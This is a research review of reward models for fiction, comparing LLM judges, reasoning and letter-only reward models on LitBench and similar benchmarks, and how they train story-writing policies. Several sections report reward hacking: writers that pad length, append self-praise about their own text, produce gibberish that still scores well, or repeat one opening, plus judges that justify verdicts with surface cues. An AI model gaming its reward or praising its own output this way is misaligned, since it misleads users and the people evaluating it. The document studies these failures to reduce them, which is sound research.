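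Yang and Jin found that LLM judges focus on a book's strengths and give good scores to books that readers rate poorly. Asking for both strengths and weaknesses made the judges too critical. One test novel, the fantasy romance *Remedial Magic*, has an average rating of 2.9. GPT-4o described its storytelling as well paced and gave the plot 3.5. NovelCritique also gave the plot 3.5, but it criticized the slow pacing and confusing changes of perspective. It scored the book 2.5 for how well it met expectations, compared with GPT-4o's 3.0.

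NovelCritique's lead may come partly from knowing how readers usually rate each genre, which would not help a reward model compare stories written for the same premise. NovelCritique also receives each book's genres and premise, and readers of some genres may rate more generously than others. From 176,000 reviews, it could have learned what a typical romance or thriller scores on Goodreads, which GPT-4o would have to guess. A baseline that predicts ratings from genre and premise alone would show how much of the lead comes from this.

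### How the comparison might change with newer models

No published test seems to compare a LitBench-trained model, StoryReward or NovelCritique with a frontier model released in 2026. The closest results include a test of public reward models by Li, Wang and colleagues in October 2026. None of those models came within eight points of the 78% on LitBench, but the largest has only 14B parameters.

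As LLM judges, the 2026 models GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better than the older Qwen3-32B on Chen, Dong and colleagues' sample from WritingPreferenceBench. But on the expert-ranked stories from *Art or Artifice?*, o3 scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o, which is about a year older. Even a fifth of that gain on LitBench would erase the small model's five-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

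Testing this properly would require forum stories posted after the frontier model's training data ends. It would also be fairer to give the frontier model some of LitBench's training pairs as examples in its prompt, since the small model learned from 43,827 of them.

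## Does reasoning before the verdict make judgements more accurate?

Studies conflict on whether generative reward models judge stories more accurately when they write an analysis before giving a verdict. Researchers had reason to expect an improvement, because language models solve far more mathematics problems when they reason first. Reward models trained on LitBench became less accurate when they learned to explain their verdicts, while a reasoning model from Alibaba agreed with professional screenwriters more often than any of its rivals did. Much of the conflict comes from how each model learned to reason.

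### Explanations copied from GPT-4.1

Fein and colleagues trained two generative reward models on pairs of stories from a forum. The one that gave only the letter of the story it preferred agreed with the votes on about 78% of LitBench's test pairs. The one trained to write an explanation like GPT-4.1's before the letter agreed on 72%, slightly less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with only a prompt.

They attribute the drop to noise that explicit reasoning adds when a model judges a narrative. The drop may also have more specific causes in the training method. GPT-4.1 agrees with the votes on only 70.2% of pairs, so a model trained to imitate its reasoning probably learns some of its mistaken preferences too. The verdict also gets very little weight in training. If an explanation has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, standard training weights all 201 equally, so the verdict gets half a percent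 of the total. The model therefore mostly learns to write like GPT-4.1, while a model that outputs only a letter is trained entirely on the verdict.

Forum users' preferences may also be hard to put into words, since written criteria captured only part of them in Spangher and colleagues' tests. A model that must reason before its verdict may miss some of what the criteria leave out, because once its explanation has praised the wrong story, it will usually pick that story.

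LitBench offers little evidence on this question, because Fein and colleagues told every LLM judge to explain before deciding and did not test them without an explanation. Longer explanations didn't go with better verdicts, as Gemma 3 12B wrote the longest and did worse than o4-mini, which wrote the shortest. The content of the explanations mattered more, at least for plot. Discussing plot was linked to correct verdicts, most strongly for Anthropic's models.

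Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning on a sample of WritingPreferenceBench, and it did about equally well both ways. *Beyond Correctness* found no advantage for reasoning judges on the full benchmark. It reported 81.8% for one reasoning reward model, but Xu and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

### How Alibaba trained a reasoning reward model

Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba also began with copied reasoning, but they filtered it heavily and then trained the model on its own verdicts. Their method has four steps:

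1. Professional screenwriters compared two continuations of a story for each of more than 4,000 pairs. They recorded which continuation was better but not why.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed each pair twice, once in each order, and gave a verdict each time. The researchers kept a pair only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs survived.
3. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters learned to reproduce the surviving analyses and verdicts.
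4. The models then practised on the pairs that had failed the filter, and on new pairs where several LLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all agreed in both orders. For each pair, a model wrote eight analyses. A correct verdict earned +1 and a wrong one −1, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that also trains story-writing models, made the better-scoring analyses more probable.

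The filter discarded about 65% of the pairs. Gemini, the teacher, scored 60.0% on the researchers' test set. If it was equally accurate on these pairs, it was right in both orders on about 35% of them, changed its verdict when the order changed on about 50%, and was wrong in both orders on about 15%. Without the filter, the training data would have included many analyses whose verdicts were little better than chance. The July 2025 version of the LitBench paper describes no such filter for GPT-4.1's explanations.

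The fourth step has a refinement. Li, Lei and colleagues multiply each reward by a weight that depends on the entropy of the analysis, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next word. They call an analysis confident if its entropy is no higher than the median of the batch. Suppose that six of the eight analyses for a pair reach the right verdict:

| Analysis | Number | Weight | Weighted reward | Reward minus group average |
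|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, right | 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.19 |
| Unsure, right | 2 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +1.19 |
| Unsure, wrong | 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.31 |
| Confident, wrong | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.81 |

The last column sets the direction and strength of the update. Without the weights, every right analysis would get +0.5 and every wrong one −1.5. The weights mean that training penalises confident mistakes most and barely reinforces correct answers the model already gives with confidence.

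The weights have the odd side effect of teaching the model to be less sure on pairs that it always gets right. If all eight verdicts are right and half the analyses are confident, the confident ones end up at −0.5 and the unsure ones at +0.5. Entropy did rise steadily while the 32B model trained, which Li, Lei and colleagues welcome as continued exploration. But this entropy measures uncertainty about the wording of the whole analysis, which isn't the same as uncertainty about the verdict.

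### What the Alibaba model achieved

Li, Lei and colleagues tested their models on 500 other pairs that screenwriters had labelled. They also trained scalar reward models on the same base models:

| Base model | Scalar reward model | Copied reasoning only | Copied reasoning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
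| Qwen2.5 32B | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0% with a prompt. With 500 pairs, the sampling error is about four points either way, so the 32B model is probably better than Claude, but the 7B model may not be. Reinforcement learning added five or six points at all three sizes, which is stronger evidence than a gain at one size.

The comparison with scalar models is weak evidence that reasoning improves accuracy. The scalar models scored 52% to 54%, barely better than guessing, whereas the best scalar model on LitBench reached 78%. A few thousand human pairs may be too few to train a scalar model. It is also unclear what data these models were trained on, because an appendix describes the training data for both kinds of model as machine annotations, while the main text starts from screenwriters' labels. Li, Lei and colleagues did not train a generative model that outputs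 only a letter, so they could not isolate the effect of reasoning.

They then used the 32B model to train a story writer, a 72B Qwen model that had already been trained further on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. They first trained the writer on roughly 5,000 excerpts from published novels, each paired with an outline, a setting and character profiles that LLMs had inferred from it. Next, they trained it with GRPO. Because the reward model can only compare two stories, they picked one draft at random from each group as a reference. Every other draft earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if not, and the reference earned 0. This method takes little computation but is crude, because when the reference is the weakest draft, all the others get the same reward and the writer learns nothing about which of them is best.

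Human annotators compared the results on 300 new prompts:

| Opponent of the trained writer | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The writer trained with a scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The scalar version in the table also lacked the entropy weights. The trained writer still won 62.7% of comparisons against a scalar version that had them, so most of its lead comes from the better reward model. But the two reward models were 68% and 54% accurate, and a judge that gave only a letter might have trained an equally good writer if it were also 68% accurate. The win over Gemini is hard to credit to reinforcement learning alone, since Li, Lei and colleagues don't report how the writer compared with Gemini before reinforcement learning.

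### Right verdicts for bad reasons

When there are only two possible verdicts, reinforcement learning that rewards correct ones often rewards bad analyses that were right by luck, and it rewards them as much as sound ones. Suppose 60% of a model's analyses identify a real difference between the stories, and these lead to the right verdict 90% of the time. The other 40% are unfounded and are right half the time. The model is then right on 74% of pairs (54% + 20%), and 27% of its correct verdicts rest on a bad analysis. In a mathematics problem with a thousand possible answers, unfounded reasoning would almost never reach the right one, so it would rarely be rewarded.

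Bad analyses can also become systematic. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, describe "rationale drift", in which a model learns to rely on a surface cue that predicts the label, such as length, and to write plausible criteria that justify choosing the longer text. In their remedy, a second model checks how much of a reference list of relevant differences the analysis covers. The reward is that share if the verdict is right and zero if it is wrong. They tested this method on general assistant tasks. It would need changes for fiction, because their definition counts most differences of style as irrelevant unless the prompt asks for a style, and style is often the reason for preferring one story to another.

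*EnGRICH*, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues, published in October 2026, takes the reference points from human critics. Its training data are 60,000 preference pairs. For 12,000 of them, people had written down why they preferred one answer, and an LLM turned these critiques into short lists of key points. A helper model learned from the lists to write one to five key points for any pair, and a second helper learned to check a critique against them. It marks each point as covered correctly (m), missing (u) or misstated (e). The critique's score is:

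score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique covers two points correctly, omits one and misstates one, its score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57. A misstatement lowers the score more than an omission does. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, however good the critique, and 1 plus a multiple of the score for a right one. When all eight critiques of a pair reach the right verdict, a reward based on verdicts alone would be the same for all of them, but this reward is highest for the best argued.

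If all eight are instead wrong, the model receives one of its failed critiques with the checker's marks, but not the correct answer, and tries again. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the failed one, so the model has a correct verdict in the group to learn from. The helper that writes the key points also keeps learning. On the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, it gets a higher reward when its points score critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. Neither helper is needed once training ends.

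The next table shows results on LitBench and WQ-Arena, which consists of the LM Arena votes in Chakrabarty and colleagues' Writing Quality benchmark. RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF are earlier methods that reward a critique for resembling a human one but measure the resemblance with a single number.

| Training | LitBench, Qwen3-4B | LitBench, Gemma 3 12B | WQ-Arena, Qwen3-4B | WQ-Arena, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
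| None (prompt only) | 62.8% | 67.0% | 55.5% | 59.6% |
| Copying human critiques | 60.5% | 63.8% | 56.6% | 61.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 64.3% | 69.3% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| GRPO on verdicts | 63.3% | 66.7% | 56.1% | 61.9% |
| RC-GRPO | 63.5% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 61.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 63.8% | 67.2% | 57.0% | 61.5% |
| EnGRICH | 65.7% | 69.6% | 61.2% | 65.2% |

EnGRICH comes first in every column, but it leads the runner-up by three to four points on WQ-Arena and by only 1.4 and 0.3 points on LitBench, where the sampling error is nearly two points. The lead is probably smaller on LitBench because the critiques all concern AI assistants' answers to general, coding, scientific and multilingual questions, and only 6,000 of the 60,000 pairs are stories. Key points learned from such critiques seem to carry over better to chat users' votes on writing than to forum readers' votes on fiction.

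When Li, Wang and colleagues removed the score from Gemma's reward, its accuracy on LitBench fell from 69.6% to 67.2%. When they stopped training the helper that writes key points once it had learned from human critics, accuracy fell to 66.1%, below the untrained model's 67.0%. They also had GPT-5.5 compare critiques of assistants' answers with human ones, using only critiques that led to correct verdicts. Without the score, 25.8% of these critiques missed the core of the human argument, compared with 17.1% with the full method. So the reward improves the reasons as well as the verdicts, though nobody has run the same check on stories. Alibaba could, because the screenwriters who labelled its 500 test pairs wrote detailed reasons for each choice.

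### Criteria written for each premise

*UniCreative*, a method published by researchers at Baidu and two universities in April 2026, gives reasoning a smaller role. The reward model first writes criteria for the prompt, which might include atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. It then reads both texts and gives its verdict. Since the criteria depend only on the prompt, the model does not state an opinion on either text before the verdict, and its verdict can still reflect qualities that the criteria don't mention.

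The training data were about 43,000 LitBench pairs and 6,000 pairs of Chinese greetings. Accuracy on LitBench rose sharply at every size of Qwen3 model:

| Size | Prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.7% | 72.8% |
| 1.7B | 54.3% | 77.6% |
| 4B | 66.6% | 79.6% |
| 8B | 68.8% | 80.7% |

The 80.7% is higher than the 78% of Fein and colleagues' best models. The paper's caption describes these figures as agreement with commercial LLM judges, probably by mistake, since the scores it lists for Claude, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek are exactly those that Fein and colleagues measured against reader votes. More importantly, the paper compares the trained models only with untrained ones and with results from other work, so the lead over Fein and colleagues could come from the newer Qwen3 base models. Training a Qwen3 8B model on the same pairs without the criteria would show how much the criteria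 add.

### When does reasoning help?

Imitation alone is a poor way to teach a story judge to reason. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared several training methods on one 4B model, using LitBench story pairs relabelled by a 32B model that had learned from the original votes. The untrained 4B model agreed with the new labels on 60.0% of pairs. Training it to copy a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning on verdicts raised it to 83.2%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they can't be compared with the 78% on the original votes, but the gap between the two methods is too large to be an accident of the labels. The paper also found that judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason before the verdict beat judges that answered with only a letter at every model size, although the reasoning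 judges were usually worse at training story writers.

But reinforcement learning on verdicts isn't enough by itself. In Li, Wang and colleagues' table, it raised LitBench accuracy by half a point for Qwen and lowered it by half a point for Gemma. The most likely reason is the training data. Raychev and colleagues used about 21,800 pairs, all stories, while stories made up a tenth of the pairs in the EnGRICH mixture. A judge seems to need story labels to learn useful reasoning about stories, just as it does to learn direct verdicts.

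Who supplied the labels may matter too. In Spangher and colleagues' tests, written criteria predicted curators' choices better than they predicted crowd votes, so reasoning should help more in predicting screenwriters' labels than Reddit's. Alibaba's results are consistent with that prediction but don't test it. Reasons written by people might help with either kind of label, since StoryER's scalar model improved when it also learned to rate and comment on aspects of the stories.

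Larger models gain more from reasoning. Size made little difference to the accuracy of Fein and colleagues' letter-only models, while their reasoning models started lower and improved with size to 74%, still below the letter-only models. Alibaba's reasoning model gained nearly four points between 7B and 32B. A developer with a small model and tens of thousands of reader votes should therefore train it to answer directly. Reasoning is worth trying with a model of 7B or more, labels from expert readers, and enough computing power for reinforcement learning. It also takes more computation per verdict, since Alibaba's models wrote 1,500 to 2,500 tokens per comparison at the end of training, and a letter-only model writes one.

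## Do more accurate reward models lead to better stories?

Benchmark accuracy matters most when a reward model is used only to choose among finished drafts. Accuracy is less closely linked to story quality when the reward model is used to train a policy, and in two experiments the policy trained with the less accurate reward model was rated higher.

### Choosing the best draft

A little statistics shows what accuracy should be worth in selection. Suppose the scores and the true quality of the drafts follow a joint bell curve. Pairwise accuracy then determines the correlation between score and quality:

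correlation = sin(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

The best of 16 random drafts lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A reward model that picks one of the 16 gains 1.77 times the correlation:

| Pairwise accuracy on the drafts | Correlation with quality | Gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations | Share of ordinary drafts that are worse than an average pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
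| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 71% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 85% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 92% |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 | 96% |

Any accuracy above 50% helps, and higher accuracy helps more. But the first column refers to drafts that one language model wrote for one premise. These drafts tend to resemble each other, so a reward model is probably less accurate on them than on a benchmark.

In the crowdworker study by Fein and colleagues, readers chose the story the LitBench-trained model ranked highest over the one it ranked lowest by 57% to 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is less accurate on LitBench, selected stories no better than chance. The more accurate model was also better at selecting stories, but the comparison covers only two models.

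Comparing the top story with the bottom one is also the easiest test of a ranking. In practice, selection replaces an ordinary draft with the top one. If an ordinary draft lies halfway between top and bottom on the Bradley-Terry scale, readers would prefer the selected story only about 54% of the time, which is a small gain for writing 64 stories.

Xia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked all 16. The researchers then compared reward models in pairs by having each model pick a story and checking which pick the annotators had ranked higher. StoryReward picked the worse story in fewer than 30% of cases, and otherwise picked the better story or the same one as the other model. The paper doesn't report the average rank of each model's picks, so it is unclear how much better StoryReward's picks are than a randomly chosen story,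 whose average rank would be 8.5.

In a second test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 stories for each prompt in EQ-Bench's creative-writing set. An LLM then used the method of Chhun and colleagues to rate each reward model's pick from 1 to 5.

| Reward model | StoryRMB accuracy | Average score of its picks |
|---|---|---|
| StoryReward (Qwen) | 75.0% | 2.72 |
| StoryReward (Llama) | 61.4% | 2.51 |
| ArmoRM | 49.7% | 2.36 |
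| Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2 27B) | 32.7% | 2.28 |
| GRM | 31.1% | 2.24 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 31.0% | 2.24 |
| QRM | 14.9% | 2.31 |

The three most accurate models also rank first, second and third here, in the same order, but QRM, the least accurate, ranks above three models with twice its accuracy. LLMs helped produce both StoryRMB's labels and these scores, so the agreement among the top three is partly circular. The human rankings are better evidence that StoryReward selects good stories.

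### How a judge trains a writer

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues published the most direct study of how a reward model's accuracy affects training. To rate thousands of new stories, they trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of LitBench's story pairs to output the letter of the better story. This reference judge agreed with the forum votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel other forum pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its labels.

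Each small judge then trained a policy:

1. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, writes two stories for a forum premise.
2. The small judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel out, the training program discards the pair.
3. An update makes the preferred story more probable and the other one less probable.
4. Every ten steps, the policy writes stories for a fixed set of premises, and the reference judge's comparisons of these stories give that stage of the policy a rating.

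The update uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only a preferred and a rejected story, not scores. For each story, let g be the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Then:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × (g_chosen − g_rejected))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β × g in place of a reward model's score. At the start of training, g is 0 for both stories and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes each of the chosen story's 1,000 tokens 2% more probable and doesn't change the rejected story's probability. The chosen story's g rises to about 20. With β = 0.02, the setting in most of the experiments, β × g is then 0.4 higher for the chosen story than for the rejected one, and the loss falls to 0.51. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point before the loss levels off.

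### More accurate judges, lower-rated writers

On fixed pairs of stories, judges that reason before giving a verdict are more accurate than judges that output only a letter. The table compares the policies that resulted when each kind of judge trained the same starting policy. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. The last column converts each lead into the share of comparisons that the letter-only judge's policy should win.

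| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the letter-only judge's policy at its best | 95% interval | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
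| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Training with the less accurate letter-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons, so repeating the training could shift the results further.

The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the table doesn't show whether reasoning itself causes the harm. A second experiment avoids this problem by using one reasoning judge at several stages of its training. The judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300 steps, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy.

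Large differences in accuracy still matter. The untrained 4B judge agreed with the reference on only about 60% of pairs. A policy that learned from an untrained letter-only judge peaked at a rating of 476, compared with 961 for one that learned from the trained version. With reasoning judges, the advantage of training didn't last. The trained judge's policy peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 that the untrained judge's policy had reached by then. During that fall, the trained judge's rating of its own policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972. Its ratings are on a separate scale from the others, but the opposite trends are the usual sign of reward hacking.

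A fixed test can miss this problem because the policy soon writes stories unlike the forum stories in the test. Some errors also do more harm than others. If a judge overrates a rare kind of story, its accuracy barely drops, but a policy that can easily produce that kind of story will learn to do so. In a related point, Raychev and colleagues argue mathematically that a wrong verdict changes the update by an amount that depends on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions.

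They suspect that reasoning judges may learn analyses that support the right labels on familiar pairs but become unreliable on new stories. That would be consistent with verdict-based rewards being able to reinforce bad analyses, though the study doesn't test this idea.

All these ratings come from a reference model that is itself a letter-only Qwen3 judge, and the small letter-only judges may simply share its biases. As a check, Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model with a different prompt compare stories from the best stage of each policy in two of the eight settings. The letter-only judges' policies won 42 of 80 comparisons (17 of 40 with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges). The researchers call this inconclusive, but the ratings for those two settings predict about 60 wins, which suggests that the reported leads are too large. No person compared the stories, so the safest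 reading is that higher accuracy on fixed pairs didn't reliably lead to better stories, and that letter-only judges haven't been shown to be superior.

### Longer answers and self-praise

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, found a similar reversal at Alibaba with different reward models. They trained a scalar reward model on about 200,000 preference pairs and a generative one on roughly 10,000 writing pairs. The generative model writes criteria and a critique, then scores both texts. On Alibaba's own Chinese creative writing test, the scalar model picked the preferred text in 64.7% of pairs and the generative model in 57.5%.

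Jia and colleagues then used each reward model to train Qwen3-32B, starting from the base model, which had no instruction training. They scored the resulting writers on 211 user requests, using an evaluation model they had fitted to human annotations. Writing-Zero, the writer trained on the generative model's verdicts, got 3.84, and the writer trained on scalar scores got 2.83. The second writer had begun to produce gibberish early in its training, yet it got the paper's highest score on the public test WritingBench, 8.87, ahead of DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. A high score on an outside benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee good writing, because a policy can exploit that benchmark's scoring too.

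Jia and colleagues measured two symptoms of reward hacking, length and self-praise. The scalar-trained writer's answers were 45% longer than Writing-Zero's. Self-praise, where the writer adds an explanation of how well its text meets the request, made up 22% of the scalar-trained writer's average answer and 4% of Writing-Zero's.

One request in the paper was for a text message that would comfort a friend after a breakup, using food as a metaphor and not mentioning the breakup. A writer trained with a scalar model headed its message with a label praising its emotional intelligence, and ended by explaining that the message balanced empathy with respect for boundaries. Such claims can raise a reward model's score without improving the message, because they add words the model associates with a good answer. The habit is also hard to remove. Asked for a farewell card for a cat that had lived with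 its owner for 15 years, the scalar-trained writer produced four versions and an analysis of its design. The writer trained with the generative model produced one card but still added five notes on the thinking behind it.

The generative model's instructions may explain part of its advantage. They cap the relevance score at 8 out of 10 for an answer with some unnecessary information, whereas a scalar model has no such rule. But Jia and colleagues also changed the learning algorithm. The generative model compared each draft with a random one from the same group, as in Li and colleagues' training, while the scalar model's writer learned with ordinary GRPO. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

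### False profundity and endless epilogues

The symptoms of reward hacking are subtler in fiction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35B Qwen3.5 model to write stories, using the Llama 8B reward model that Fein and colleagues had released with LitBench. At each of 200 training steps, the Qwen model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 premises. Throughout training, GLM 5.2, a general-purpose language model, also rated its stories from 0 to 100 for EQ-Bench.

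The reward model's score kept rising, but the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end. By then almost all the writer's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the premise. The writer's reasoning before the story mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the source of the premises, in 59% of cases, up from 1% at the start, although the reward model never received this reasoning.

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties while training runs:

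1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories, marked as above or below the average score for their premise. It looks for faults in the above-average stories.
2. If it finds the same fault in stories for at least two premises, it writes a description. At most one new penalty joins the list each time, and a second check rejects duplicates.
3. A smaller model checks every new story against the list.
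4. The training program subtracts 0.5 from a story's score for each penalty that applies, and drops a penalty when no story triggers it any more.

Suppose one story scores 12.0 and triggers four penalties, and another scores 10.5 and triggers none. The penalties lower the first score to 10.0, so the update favors the second story.

Over 200 steps the method found 15 faults in the stories. The table lists six of them:

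| Fault | Step when added | What the checking model looks for |
|---|---|---|
| False profundity | 10 | Characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or go in circles |
| Excessive length | 25 | The story runs well past 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues |
| Cosmic stakes | 40 | The hero's importance grows absurdly, as with a sheep that keeps a continent from destruction |
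| Sentimental epilogue | 50 | After the climax, several paragraphs repeat the theme and feelings, then end on a poetic line |
| Instant conversion | 95 | A villain or skeptic gives in after one short speech, often in tears |
| Hidden heroism | 135 | A third party reveals that the hero's guilty act secretly saved many lives |

Another penalty, added at step 15, covered random foreign characters and malformed words in the middle of sentences. Training a reward model on readable forum stories does little to teach it that such text is bad.

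Length was also a recurring problem, and Baldo and colleagues' method added a penalty for it at step 25 and again at step 45. The need for a penalty is surprising because LitBench's pairs are balanced for length. But the pairs include no story over about 1,500 words, so the reward model was scoring stories longer than any in its training data.

Several of the other faults look like exaggerations of the twists and warm family scenes that forum voters enjoy. A policy that learns these preferences without limit could well end up writing stories of hidden heroism with tearful epilogues.

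With penalties, the writer peaked at 62.1 on EQ-Bench and finished at 60.5, nearly six points above the writer trained on the reward model alone. But GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and gave the EQ-Bench scores. Training a writer to avoid what GLM 5.2 penalizes should raise its scores from GLM 5.2, whether or not readers agree with the penalties. For their second task, clinical counseling, Baldo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with two other LLMs and got the same ranking. They don't report such a check for stories, and no people judged the stories.

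In their counseling experiments, Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the reward model instead. They added about 15,000 training pairs that taught it to reject the faults they had found. Its accuracy stayed at about 78.5%, and the policy then exploited mostly new faults. If the same holds for fiction, a list of known faults is more useful when it can grow during training than when builders set it in advance.

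### The same story every time

A policy can also raise its score by repeatedly writing the same well-liked story. In Raychev and colleagues' setting with a 4B policy and a 4B letter-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories at its highest-rated stage began with the same line.

Reward models can't easily detect repetition across stories. They score a story alone or compare two stories for one premise, and an opening that works well for one premise may work for a thousand. The repetition is visible only across premises, which is also how a regular user would notice it. Dynalize's checking model also evaluates one story at a time. It can penalize a listed fault that recurs, but it can't measure variety.

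Commercial models have a related problem. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, which included character names, places and professions. The researchers could inspect the post-training data of one model, OLMo 3, and found the words in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data, or 3.9%. They conclude that the words' frequency in the training data can't explain why they are so common in the generated stories.

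Preferences could explain the recurring names, settings and professions, because repeated selection amplifies a small advantage. Suppose 4% of a model's stories contain a lighthouse, and when only one of two drafts has one, a judge prefers that draft 60% of the time. Suppose also that after each round the model learns to write lighthouse stories as often as they appeared among the winners. After 20 rounds, about two thirds of its stories would contain a lighthouse. This example is invented, but it fits the account in *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which credits Hamilton and Mimno with tracing the recurring elements to preference data. The same paper cites work in which RLHF made answers less varied than instruction training alone did.

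A reward model that agrees with readers on every benchmark pair could still train a policy that writes the same excellent story for everybody, because the pairs don't test whether a reader has seen the story before.

### Did people prefer the trained writers' stories?

In a few studies, people compared texts a model wrote before and after reinforcement learning, and they usually preferred the later ones. Jia and colleagues used their generative reward model to train a second writing model, Writing-R1, from a model that already followed instructions. Human evaluators judged Writing-R1's text better than the starting model's in 47 of 166 cases, worse in 13 and about equal in 106. Liu and colleagues had one annotator compare 50 pairs of very short retellings without knowing which model wrote them. The annotator preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning 72% of the time, but with only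 50 pairs, the sampling error is about 12 percentage points either way.

These results show that training on automatic verdicts can improve writing, but there is little human evidence on whether more accurate verdicts improve it more. Evaluators compared Writing-R1 with a writer trained on the more accurate scalar model, which scored seven points higher on the creative-writing test. They preferred Writing-R1 in 28 cases and the other writer in 18, with 120 ties. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so readers did not clearly prefer either writer, and the scalar model's advantage produced no visible gain in the writing.

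Annotators preferred the story writer trained by Li and colleagues at Alibaba to one trained with a much less accurate scalar reward model, which suggests that accuracy does help. The accuracy gap was 14 points, twice the gap in the other study. Both studies also changed the type of reward model along with its accuracy, so neither isolates the effect of accuracy. A clean test would train several writers on versions of one reward model that differ only in how many preference pairs they learned from. Readers would then compare the stories without knowing which writer produced them, and each would read several stories per writer so that repetition across stories counts against that writer.
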